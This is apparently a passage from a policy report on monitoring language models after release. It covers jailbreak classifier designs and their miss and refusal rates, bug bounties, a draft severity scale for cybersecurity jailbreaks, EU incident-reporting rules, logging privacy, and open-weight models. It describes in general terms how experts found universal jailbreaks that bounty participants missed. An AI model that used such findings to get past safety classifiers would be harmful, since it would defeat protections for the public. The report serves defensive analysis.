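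| Design | Computing cost, with the oldest design as 100 | High-risk weaknesses per million attempts | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, classifier if needed | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

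The clearest improvement is the drop in computation. If the oldest design adds about 23% to the computation needed to run a model, the newest would add less than 1%, which gives a developer little reason to leave any conversation unchecked.

The improvement in refusals is smaller than Anthropic's main comparison suggests. Its researchers compare the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the first system, but their own version of the old design refused only 0.073% of queries. Two intermediate designs refused fewer queries than the newest one. A rate of 0.05% still means 5,000 refusals in every ten million queries, and nearly all of the refused queries are probably harmless.

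The evidence that the newest design is harder to break is also limited. Testers found one high-risk weakness in about 198,000 attempts on it, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the oldest design. At the oldest design's rate, we would expect 3.7 weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, and the chance of finding at most one would be about 12% (e^(−3.7) × (1 + 3.7)). The newest design may well be stronger, but chance could also explain the difference.

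Developers can reduce a classifier's false alarms after launch by retraining it. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it had not yet built a classifier that could reliably separate harmless questions from dangerous ones. In August 2026, after consulting experts, it rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, used those rules to generate new training examples, and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model fell by about 85%.

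This is a large benefit for people who want help understanding a lab result. But the announcement doesn't give the share of harmful requests that the new classifier misses, so outsiders can't tell how much safety, if any, Anthropic gave up. A developer that loosens a safeguard should publish both figures.

### Reports from users and researchers

Outsiders often find weaknesses that a developer's own monitors miss. They need a reason to report these weaknesses and a contact address that someone reads.

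After Fable 5's suspension, Anthropic opened a program on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks. It also said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. It plans to start deploying temporary protections against the most serious jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. It has promised to notify the US government about significant jailbreaks and to share new safeguards so officials can test them independently.

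A bounty, which pays people for the weaknesses they report, gives an attacker a reason to disclose a jailbreak instead of saving it. But a bounty can easily miss weaknesses. One design in the tests for *Constitutional Classifiers++* used a small classifier and a larger one. No bounty participant found a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight questions from this design, but experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it, with a lot of effort and automated tools. A program that pays only for universal jailbreaks also gives people little reason to report a narrow one.

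### Scoring severity

A developer with hundreds of reports needs to know which to fix first. Anthropic and several partners have drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which uses four scores to rate a cybersecurity jailbreak from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
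| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | One vulnerability | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt that works almost at once |
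| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a secret kept by a trusted reporter | Already public or easy to guess |

The sum of the scores determines the lowest level the jailbreak can receive. Reviewers can raise the level, for example if there is no quick fix or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another weakness, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets a 0.

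Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have received a higher rating because the capability gain would have been large. A jailbreak that leads a model to find it today is rated 0, because every scanner already detects it. IT Brief New Zealand notes that a jailbreak can also count as severe if it greatly reduces the expertise, time or resources an attacker needs.

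Under these rules, Amazon's technique for Fable 5 would also score 0 if Anthropic's tests of other models were right. It would probably have scored high for discoverability, but scoring would have stopped before that axis.

Using existing tools as the baseline keeps developers from treating every bypass as an emergency. It also makes one company's rating depend on other companies' safeguards. Suppose five developers release models that can write the same dangerous program, and the same simple prompt gets past the safeguards on all five models. Each developer could give its own weakness a 0 because the program is available from the other four, although fixing all five models would make the program harder to get. Regulators should therefore be careful about treating a 0 as permission to leave a weakness open.

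A low rating can also be premature. Someone who reports that a prompt exposes one flaw may not have tried the prompt on anything harder, so a developer should test similar requests before scoring the report. The developer also has an interest in rating its own model's flaws low, which is a good reason to have outsiders check the scores.

The scale covers only cybersecurity, so it can't be used to rank a jailbreak that gets a model to help with psychological manipulation, the area where Fable 5.1 did worst in Nicola Franco's tests. 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* presents a broader system called JEF, which scores jailbreak methods for severity, flexibility and real-world impact. Anthropic describes its own scale as an early draft and has asked for criticism from researchers, companies and governments.

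### What the EU code requires

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out a voluntary way to meet those duties, though developers can show they comply in other ways. According to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*, Google and OpenAI agreed to follow the code, while Meta refused, saying it went far beyond the Act.

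Companies that sign the code must monitor their models after release. The code suggests methods such as user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, bounties, and searches of public forums and software repositories, but it doesn't prescribe a particular set or specify details such as how many attacks to run each week. If a company can no longer show that a model's risks are acceptable, or expects that it soon won't be able to, it must add protections and assess the risks again. Where necessary, it must also restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

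The code gives outside testers unusually strong rights. Unless a model qualifies as similarly safe to one already assessed, the company must give enough independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version. They must also get access to the version with the fewest safeguards, so they can check whether a refusal comes from the model itself or from the safeguards around it. The company may not train on their test prompts without permission, so a private test set can stay useful for longer.

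The company also may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its disclosure rules and avoid harm such as deliberate disruption or misuse of personal data. It can delay publication of their findings by at most 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. Those six weeks are usually enough to update a classifier but may not be enough to retrain a model.

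#### Incident reports

Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* explains that the Act itself, in Article 55, requires developers of these models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. The deadlines in the code depend on the harm. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer has two days to report if its model has led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days after a serious cybersecurity breach.

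Other deadlines run up to 15 days, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The developer must then send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The report must cover the chain of events, the model's part in them, the root cause and the corrections made. Signatories must also give users and companies that build on their models a clear way to report incidents, so the publisher should know whom to contact.

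These deadlines apply to serious incidents, which usually don't include a jailbreak that a researcher finds before anyone gets hurt. Amazon's finding probably wouldn't have triggered a deadline, because it involved test code and no known victim. The rules are therefore more likely to produce a record of attacks that caused harm than of weaknesses that could lead to it.

The Commission has had the power to enforce the rules since August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can demand information, get access to a model or order a recall. Developers may still hesitate to report an incident that makes them look careless. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, but it is unclear whether this will hold in practice.

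### Privacy

To monitor live use, a company has to store and process what people write, which may include medical questions, private arguments and confidential code. Most of those people have done nothing wrong. Keeping more conversations helps the company find more attacks, but it also increases the damage a leak or a curious employee can do.

Deleting conversations quickly protects users but makes past attacks harder to trace. In the earlier example, the publisher's weakness opened on April 1 and someone reported it on May 15. If the publisher kept conversations for 30 days, as Anthropic does for Fable 5, it could look back only to April 15 and couldn't check whether anyone had used the weakness in the first two weeks.

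A company can reduce the conflict by having software check every conversation and staff read only those it flags. It can then delete ordinary conversations on schedule and keep confirmed jailbreaks for longer, with names and other personal details removed. Separating a jailbreak from its payload helps, since the payload often contains the most sensitive details. This helps less with persuasive prompts, where the personal story may itself be the jailbreak.

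The company should also consider who else sees the text. Piet and colleagues used OpenAI's services to flag harmful answers and separate payloads, which was reasonable for research data. If a hospital did the same with its patients' conversations, it would be sending them to another company. It could instead run a small classifier on its own computers, though this might be less accurate. The EU code lists privacy-preserving logging among its suggested methods, but leaves the choice to the developer.

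Privacy also limits what outsiders can learn about monitoring. Piet and colleagues would have preferred to test their detectors on real traffic from AI companies, but privacy restrictions prevented this, so they simulated most of their jailbreaks from votes on a website. Companies could help by running researchers' detectors on their own traffic and publishing the error rates without releasing any conversations.

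### Open weights

A company can monitor live use only if the conversations pass through a system it controls. When someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computer, the developer can't see the prompts or the answers. The developer can still search forums for jailbreaks and take reports, but it can't measure how often people use those jailbreaks.

Fixes have the same limit. A company that hosts an open model for customers can put an updated classifier in front of it, as Sangfor does, but someone who runs a private copy can leave the classifier out. Regulators can order a developer to stop distributing a model, but the order won't delete the copies that people already have. The EU code partly reflects this, since a developer's duty to protect a model's weights from theft ends once the developer has published them.

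Developers of open models therefore have to find as many weaknesses as they can before release. The code suggests that a developer could begin by offering a model only through its own service and expand access as monitoring results come in. During that period, the developer can watch for attacks, repair the model and, if necessary, withhold the weights. After publication, a repaired version protects only the people who install it, and people who want harmful answers have no reason to install it.
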